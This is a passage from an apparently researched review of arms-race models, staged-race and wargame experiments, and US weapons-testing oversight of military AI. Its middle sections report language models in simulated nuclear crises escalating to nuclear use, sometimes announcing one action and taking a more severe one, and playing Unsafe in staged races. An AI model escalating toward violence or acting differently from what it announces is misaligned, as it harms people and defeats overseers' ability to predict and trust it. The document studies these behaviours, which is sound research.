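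| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most advanced version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If they become tied at level 2, both deploy the safer version | 4% |
| 18% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the safer version. If tied, both deploy their most advanced | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most advanced versions at once | 17% |

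Reducing the danger per attempt from 22% to 16% would have roughly quadrupled the total chance of disaster, because the states would no longer have been frightened into waiting. Further reductions would lower the total again, but it would still be over 5% even if the danger per attempt were just above 5%, the lowest value the example allows. The states would therefore have been better off with the more dangerous technology.

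The jumps are this sharp partly because states can choose between only a few versions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models three AI companies that can choose any research speed, and finds a milder effect. In his baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Safety research that is 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. This risk compensation offsets about a quarter of the gain.

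Making a technology safer can increase the overall risk only if states are currently holding back. When enmity is high, they may already be deploying the most dangerous version they have, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a case where states could stop holding back, since militaries had avoided fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes. Some progress on reliability might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough while substantial dangers remain.

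### When restraint holds, and how secrecy weakens it

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when competitors will voluntarily slow down. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The players are two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

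At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance its capability, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur only when either firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. In the simplest version, it then occurs at a constant rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

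Racing means that both firms advance at full speed, and pacing means that both keep level with safety. If they race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), since each firm's progress undoes part of the other's gain. If the danger λ is smaller than this extra growth, pacing fails because either firm would do better by racing. If a firm's rival will race in any case, the firm can choose only its own speed. Racing then adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits, and it races if λ is smaller than that.

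With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Above 1, only pacing is stable. Between the thresholds, both are stable because each firm has reason to do what it expects its rival to do, so identical firms facing the same danger could end up either racing or pacing.

Faster progress on safety lowers both thresholds and makes pacing easier, but it does not always remove the temptation to race, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capability can.

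Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other notices and starts racing, and it keeps that lead for as long as the race lasts. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper one it can survive any delay. Between them, it survives only if L is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay that pacing can survive is 0.09 arbitrary time units when λ is 0.6 and 0.61 when λ is 0.9, so the delay can be about seven times as long when the danger is greater.

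This result supports transparency agreements, at least where rivals can check each other's claims. It is also discouraging for military AI, where rivals could take a long time to notice an advance in software.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The models differ in when players choose, how a race ends and whose weapon can cause the disaster.

| Model | What each player chooses | How the race ends | Who can cause the disaster |
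|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety, once | The best performer wins for certain | The winner |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Level of safety, once | The better performer probably wins | The winner, or both in one version |
| Stafford and colleagues | Whether to deploy, and which version, in each period | Someone succeeds or causes a disaster | Either state |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Only a disaster ends it | Whoever is ahead |
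| Gan | Speed of research, once | Every lab reaches the same milestone, and early arrival improves its odds of a prize | Any lab |

The most robust finding is that more decisive races are more dangerous. It holds both in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where states choose how safe to be, and in Gan's, where companies choose how fast to go. In Gan's model, halving decisiveness cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

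More enmity never reduces the risk in the three models of states or teams competing for a single victory. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no winner, and its closest equivalent to enmity is β, the harm a rival's progress does to a firm. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the example above makes pacing easier, because it lowers the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. When most of what each side gains by racing comes at the other's expense, both lose less by slowing down together. The usual claim that enmity raises the risk is therefore probably right for a race to a decisive weapon, but less certain for a long rivalry that neither side expects to win outright.

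Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends heavily on what happens when a laggard catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, catching up only makes the laggard a stronger threat, so the leader gives up safety. Stafford and colleagues assume that the laggard also learns to use its weapon more safely as it catches up. Both effects seem realistic, and neither paper offers evidence on which is larger for actual weapons.

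The models disagree about openness mostly because they make different assumptions about timing. States that choose only once can use information to decide how much risk to take, but not to respond to each other. If they can respond, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, information lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Arms competitions last for years and governments react to each other, so the case for openness is probably stronger than Armstrong and colleagues' first results suggest. Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which companies publish their discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He notes that foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

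All the models assume that players work out their best choices correctly, and researchers have begun to test this assumption in staged races. Stafford and colleagues also make a favourable assumption by reporting the least risky outcome when several are stable.

### What researchers would have to measure

Nobody has measured the main quantities in these models for a real pair of states. The lead of 0.2 in the first example has no unit; it means that the leader could go a fifth of the way from no precautions to full precautions and still perform as well as a rival that took none. To apply the formula to a drone or a missile-warning system, researchers would need to know how much each reduction in the chance of failure delays the system or worsens its performance. Test records could supply part of the answer, since they show how long trials took and which faults they found, but not how much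 danger remained from faults that no trial found.

Enmity is even harder to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it depends on the stakes as well as on hostility, so they expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race to build the next fighter jet. Private papers may eventually show whether leaders thought a rival's lead was nearly as bad as a catastrophe, but they won't give a figure such as 0.5. The models of a race for a single victory also leave out any state that would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

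Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest estimating decisiveness from how confident officials sound about rapid progress. This is a poor measure when the officials are also asking for money, as the promoters of the Navy's rail gun were. Gan estimates that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize by 2.5, but he got this figure by assuming that companies put half their computing power into research and then finding the value that would make them do so. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also a judgement, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A history of how often the first state to field a new weapon gained a lasting advantage would be better evidence of decisiveness.

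Researchers would also need to know who is harmed when a weapon fails. Many failures mainly hurt the side that fielded it. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was quickly adopting new aircraft. This gap matters less than the others, because the main results of Stafford and colleagues hold even if a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

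Finally, states act on the lead they think they have, so researchers would need each government's estimates of its rival when it decided to deploy, as well as the true gap in capability. For the missile race of the 1950s, they can compare American estimates with the number of missiles the Soviet Union actually had. For military AI, governments keep most such estimates secret, and there is no agreed way to measure the capabilities being estimated.

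## Experiments with staged races and simulated crises

Researchers test whether people behave as the race models assume by giving them the rules of a race, paying them according to how well they do, and recording every move. Some have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same race and into simulated international crises. The races are relevant to whether rivalry leads to early fielding, and the crises to misjudgement and armed response. However, the responses in the simulations are threats and attacks during a crisis, while the claim about armed response is mainly that states build more weapons afterwards.

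### People in a staged race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and randomly paired them to represent two companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move advanced a player 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

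At the end of a race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

The researchers publicly registered their predictions before the experiment so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time, and players' choice of gamble did not predict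 how often they did so.

Players who calculated carefully would probably not have produced the first result. When the researchers solved a simplified version of the game with four strategies, the best strategies led to Unsafe play throughout at 60% and Safe play throughout at 90%. The payoffs may explain the result. The table shows the payoffs that the rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

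| How the players behave | Average points at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One plays Unsafe once, the other never | 109 for the first | 103 for the first | 99 for the first |

A player facing a careful rival could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, which carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. The temptation to take the first risk was therefore almost as strong at 90% as at 10%. Similarly, a player in Armstrong and colleagues' model needs only a slight edge to win.

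The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the others behaved, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in play was no longer statistically significant in analyses that controlled for nationality, age, sex, willingness to take risks and the influence that two players in the same race have on each other.

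### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest pattern was that players tended to take risks after a rival did. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe had about a 70% chance if the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round.

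This result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. In an analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the players were matched at random, any resemblance within pairs probably comes from their influence on each other. It is less certain that they were copying the latest move, since they may have settled into a shared habit over several rounds.

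The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and it doesn't justify the word "drives" in the paper's title. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe would have had about a 57% chance if one step further behind, and 43% if one step further ahead. If position made no difference, an effect this large would appear by chance 4.8% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When the analysis left out each player's first move, the figure was 11.3%. After a round in which a player had played Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind was associated with a slightly lower chance of playing Unsafe.

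Players who were behind also had a reason to play Unsafe besides trying to catch up. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect an extra 1.4 points, worth less than 3 pence, in every round by doing so.

The experiment's treatment of risk also limits how far its results apply to weapons. In most of the formal models, a disaster harms both sides. In the experiment, the setback hit only a winner who had taken the risk, and the rival lost nothing from it, so players never had to consider whether their haste might ruin someone else or a rival's haste might ruin them. That risk is closer to the risk of fielding an aircraft likely to crash with its own crew aboard than to that of fielding unreliable missile-warning software. The difference matters less for Stafford and colleagues' model, which does not depend on a shared disaster.

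Older experiments on contests give some independent support to the models. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning and when more of the prize goes to the winner. The first finding fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a competitor who has fallen behind takes risks out of desperation. The second fits the prediction about enmity, because giving the winner a larger share widens the gap between winning and losing.

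These results are some evidence that rivalry can make people less careful. But the participants were playing for a bonus of at most £5 in a game that took minutes, whereas a defence ministry has analysts, regulations and months in which to decide. Every participant also had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from the effect of the higher pay for Unsafe moves. The researchers acknowledge several of these limits, including that the patterns they found are associations and may not be causal.

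### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models through the same race and through versions with three to five players. They were wary of treating a model's moves as a strategy, because a model can answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" in the correct format without having followed the game. To play well, it has to keep track of its position. For example, a model that has made three Safe moves and four Unsafe ones has advanced 9 steps, and with a maximum risk of 60% would face a 34% chance of a setback if it won at that point.

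The researchers therefore tested the models before interpreting their play, using 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of a race. Models that could repeat the rules accurately sometimes failed to reconstruct the current state or calculate an expected payoff. Giving a model correct arithmetic or changing the labels it used for its answers could also alter its later moves, even though neither changed the rules of the game.

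The models had no common style of play. Some with similar overall rates of Unsafe moves responded quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move and to being behind. Pham and colleagues conclude that an overall rate can hide these differences, and that a model which matches the human average may do so through faulty calculation.

Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the amount of Unsafe play either. The effect varied with the model and its persona, a sentence in its instructions that described the company's executive as, for example, cooperative or hostile to rivals. Comparing group sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the payoffs change too. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player one. The prize is so large that this difference should hardly matter to a player who calculates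 correctly, but the questions showed that some of the models don't.

If new labels can change a model's moves, those moves are poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk, and even weaker evidence of how a government would behave. Pham and colleagues say their findings apply only to the models, instructions and settings they tested. The same caution applies to simulated crises, where a model has far more to track.

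### Three language models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads but a much larger army.

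On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at once. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, but the software scored each one for severity. The side whose action scored higher generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

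Payne also built in accidents. Each time a side took an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The software told that side about the accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

The table shows how far each model went, as a share of its 14 appearances. Games against a copy of itself count as two.

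| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and signals, or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure has circulated with two meanings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for signals, such as putting nuclear forces on alert. A quotation from Payne on the same page uses it for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Both figures come from the paper, in which both sides sent nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games and at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of 21.

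The second figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. It appears to count every action numbered at or above limited nuclear use, and two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities. Payne notes three occasions when a side made such a threat and the scoring rules discounted it because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. The paper reports that 76% of games reached these threats or went further.

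Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini 3 Flash chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the opponent was about to launch a massive first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less severe and an accident turned it into an all-out attack. These two cases show how such an escalation could happen without either side choosing it, but not how likely it is, because Payne assumed the accident rate.

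### How the models misjudged each other

One of those games illustrates misjudgement. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were playing a scenario in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government and the game would end on turn 20. GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took. On turn 19, Gemini 3 Flash noted this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, but the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities that it had not intended.

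Other models made errors of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when its actions were mild, but it usually went further than announced when they were more severe. Its opponents could see this in the record of past turns but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, while Gemini 3 Flash tended to expect less. A model that overestimates the threat may attack because it expects to be attacked, and one that underestimates it may provoke an attack without noticing.

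Threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. After actions at the level of nuclear use, the figure was 18% according to the main text and 14% (4 of 28) according to an appendix. If crises worked like this, a false alarm or an accidental launch would be hard to contain, because each side would respond to the other's last action with something at least as severe. But the game's rules rewarded that kind of response.

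### How the rules encouraged escalation

The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, so models that showed restraint tended to lose. A concession usually gave away ground and earned nothing in return, which makes it less puzzling that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne calls this result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming." Nuclear war wore down both sides' forces, and the game ended if both launched everything on the same turn, but the scoring had no separate penalty for the people killed. A real leader who fired first would probably expect to lose cities in return.

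The written scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. According to the one in which Gemini 3 Flash started a full nuclear war, hesitation meant annihilation and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, backing down would make allies defect. A third included the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, but added that "all options must be considered" when the nation faced destruction.

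Even so, the scenarios did not determine what the models did. In the first-strike scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 opened by returning its forces to their starting positions because it judged the intelligence about an imminent attack uncertain. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was also restrained against the other models, and it lost all four games.

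With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and reached the level of nuclear use in every one. Payne suggests that training had given it a strong preference for restraint, which gave way when defeat was close and final. A deadline resembles the pressure Horowitz describes on a state that expects to lose quickly. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the imminent first strike and the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them, and it would cost little because the players are software.

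The simulation had no human players for comparison either. Payne considers whether the models treated nuclear weapons so casually because they do not feel the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. He also considers whether the taboo among humans looks stronger than it is because no crisis has yet put it under enough pressure. The games cannot show which explanation is right. Twenty-one games is also a small sample for comparing three models across seven scenarios, and all three companies have since released newer models.

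### Earlier simulations with language models

Payne's results had precursors. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between the opponents they faced.

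Lamparth's study compares models with experts, so it is more useful than Payne's for judging whether a model is a good stand-in for a person. Payne objects that such studies mostly use single decisions or simplified payoffs, so players cannot build a reputation or learn from an opponent's earlier moves. His own games allow both, but their long and complicated rules themselves influence the outcome. The models of 2024 are now outdated, and the tendency to escalate might have been particular to them. Newer models also escalated in Payne's games, which suggests it was not, although neither his study nor the earlier ones can show how a model would behave under instructions that penalized escalation.

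### A wargame that rewarded caution

The National Security Institute at George Mason University, near Washington, tried something similar in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries played the alliance, while ChatGPT played Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by warships anchors in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and NATO has to decide whether the platform is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis.

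The organisers gave ChatGPT a list of Russian priorities and a score for each option. The score included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In each turn, ChatGPT weighed the priorities of institutions such as the defence and foreign ministries, then produced a single national decision.

ChatGPT kept up the pressure but stopped short of open war and never made a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil, staged film of the boarding and covert underwater activity. These measures divided the attachés. Some wanted to keep up the pressure on Russia, while others feared losing the argument in public.

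Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found many of these moves realistic but thought the overall behaviour too calm. They said the real Russian leadership is more volatile, and one compared how it handles escalation to a repeated game of chicken. According to Wolfe, the behaviour was probably calm because the penalty rewarded caution and because language models learn from a great deal of text that presents states as rational.

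The second reason is doubtful as a general explanation, because the models in Payne's games also learned from such text and escalated readily. The difference in the rules seems more important. One simulation gave territory to the side that went further, and the other deducted points for going too far. The models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a defence ministry testing whether a language model is dangerous in a crisis could get either answer, depending on how it wrote the instructions.

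The wargame offers some evidence on misjudgement by people. Participants said they could not work out what the simulated Russia was trying to achieve, partly because the organisers had not required the model to explain why it preferred one option to another. Some also said the model's fast replies put them under constant pressure to reassess the risks. Both remarks fit the fear that opponents will struggle to understand machines that act quickly and without explanation. But they are impressions from a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

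### People working with automated systems

In these simulations, language models stand in for leaders. Armed forces are more likely to keep people in charge and give them automated weapons or advisory software, as they have already done in current wars. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government, studied people in charge of automated weapons in a wargame published in 2020. Human players managed a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, with AI and autonomous systems in wide use.

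The RAND researchers reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. This signal would be hard to trust in a real crisis, since the opponent would have to take the other side's word for the setting. The main objection is that this was one game about weapons that mostly did not exist yet, so the organisers had to decide how the weapons would behave. The game is better evidence of how people might use such weapons than of how often the weapons would start a war.

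Automation may also be attractive because it is hard to stop. *Out of the Loop Again*, which sets out the case for automating nuclear retaliation, also reports survey experiments. According to Payne's description of the results, automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Leaders who believe this have a reason to field such a system early and announce that they cannot easily switch it off. That same difficulty would make an error very dangerous. The experiments asked people about hypothetical threats, so they are weaker evidence of how leaders respond to real ones.

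The most relevant experiment on advice from software examined automation bias. In a survey published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants then received advice from a human or an AI system and could change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the system's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern fits Horowitz's later argument that the danger is greatest while enthusiasm runs ahead of experience.

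If the pattern holds for soldiers, a military that rushes a new system into service and trains its crews only briefly could end up with operators who know enough to trust the system but too little to question it. The experiment does not establish this, because most participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft, and no lives depended on their answers. A trained crew might be more sceptical, or it might be more inclined to follow the machine because it has only seconds to decide and will be blamed for missing a real attack.

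## What test offices and auditors report about weapons fielded early

Defence ministries have testing rules and staff to enforce them, whereas players in the staged races could give up safety without asking anyone. In the United States, government auditors publish reports on how well the rules work. These reports can show where a military tested too little before fielding a weapon, but they contain less about whether fear of a rival was the reason. The most useful recent document on that question is a memorandum on AI that the US defence secretary issued in January 2026.

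### How the United States tests a weapon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of test. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to find faults in the design. Government testers run operational tests, traditionally on weapons from a small first production batch. Live-fire tests measure how well a weapon destroys a target and how well it survives a hit.

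The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that oversees operational and live-fire testing. By law, the director must approve the operational test plan of every major weapons programme, and the programme can't go into full production until the operational tests are complete. The director then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat.

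The director cannot veto a weapon, however. Senior procurement officials decide whether to produce it, though the defence secretary can overrule them and Congress can refuse to fund it. A weapon can therefore enter service despite a bad report, and troops sometimes receive weapons from the first batch before testing ends.

The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for fielding weapons, meant to take no more than five years. It skips many of the usual steps and falls outside the formal mandate of the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office can still choose to oversee middle-tier programmes, and in fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110. The Army, Navy and Air Force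 have their own test organisations, which may have tested the other 95 or so, but the independent office was not checking that work.

Staff at the test office warned GAO that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require, but they did not report that any service had done so.

### "Speed wins"

In a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told commanders and senior officials that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

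In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth does not define the term or estimate either risk. His ranking of the two risks is the kind of judgement Danzig expected from officials who cannot estimate the chance of an accident.

Several of his orders put this judgement into practice. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest AI models within 30 days of public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration, and their managers must report every month on how fast they are deploying. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Hegseth does not discuss how frequent updates complicate testing, since results for one model may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

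Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth calls for eliminating blockers to a list of things that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording leaves it unclear whether testing is itself a blocker or something that blockers hold up. The end of the sentence suggests the first reading, as does an earlier order. GAO notes that in November 2025 Hegseth told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements.

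The memorandum also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Operational testing of major programmes is required by statute, so the board cannot waive it, but the middle tier has less protection.

Hegseth's memorandum is unusually clear evidence that a government has told its military to accept more technical risk because it believes it is in a race. It is less clear evidence of fear, because Hegseth names no rival country, attributes the race partly to the pace of American AI companies, and claims that the United States already leads. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state with a larger lead can take more precautions, but Hegseth draws almost the opposite conclusion. His position would make sense if he expected the lead to disappear quickly, but the memorandum contains no estimate of how long it will last.

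He also refers to "the AI arms race", the phrase Scharre wanted officials to stop using because rivals might respond by taking shortcuts. The memorandum records only what Hegseth ordered, so testers and auditors would have to determine whether anyone then fielded a system too early.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The number of posts later rose to 45.

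The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the workload grew from about two programmes per authorised post to almost four.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in June 2026, describes the consequences of the reorganisation. Staff had to take on more programmes, often in areas where they had no expertise. Military Times reports that electronic warfare was one of these areas. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Tables in the GAO report show that by January 2026 the cyber unit had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare unit had 5 of 19. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose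 responsibilities included emerging technologies.

The staff told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. A documented fault is less dangerous, because a crew that knows its radar confuses two kinds of aircraft can check before firing. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Such cases will be hard to confirm because the office that would normally document them lost most of its staff.

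GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should require the test office to oversee middle-tier programmes. Congress had told the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but that report was overdue in May 2026.

The cuts weaken a safeguard against fielding weapons too early, but they are poor evidence that rivalry causes early fielding. Hegseth's stated reasons included saving money, and the available accounts of his order mention no foreign weapon that the United States had to match.

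### Ten AI projects

The Pentagon already had a policy meant to prevent careless use of AI. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, and in May 2021 the deputy defence secretary set out six "responsible AI tenets" for applying them. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, safeguards throughout a product's life, checks on its requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and a trained workforce. In 2022, the department listed 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice.

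GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how well this has worked. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of them, including tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions. The results appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR:

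- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the requirements for their system were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is the least worrying, because testing is meant to find risks and a team that reported none may not have looked. How worrying the second is depends on the exact wording. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the same four as having no requirements that matched the tenets, which is worse than having some requirements that didn't match.

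The third answer seems the most serious. AI systems are brittle, so some failures will appear only in use, and somebody has to watch for them. An official who does not know whether monitoring is planned may work in a different part of the project, but it's also possible that nobody has planned any monitoring.

Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a binding instruction. A project could ignore them and still test its system thoroughly. The survey therefore identifies weak safeguards but does not show that any of the ten systems went into service too early.

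The office responsible for promoting the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. They did not expect to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising.

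GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both. NPR found that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report.

Hegseth's memorandum had meanwhile changed what "responsible AI" means. He uses the term to call for models without ideological "tuning" and contracts that allow any lawful military use, whatever the supplier's own policy. He also ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The 2022 plan had treated responsible AI as a way to go faster, on the theory that troops would adopt systems sooner if they had good reason to trust them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument to Military Times, saying that responsible AI should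 be considered the same as AI that works in operations. If he is right, safety and performance conflict less than the race models assume.

Some recent orders favour less testing, but Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says a White House memorandum on AI and national security calls for a test range for AI and an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

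### Whether less testing means faster weapons

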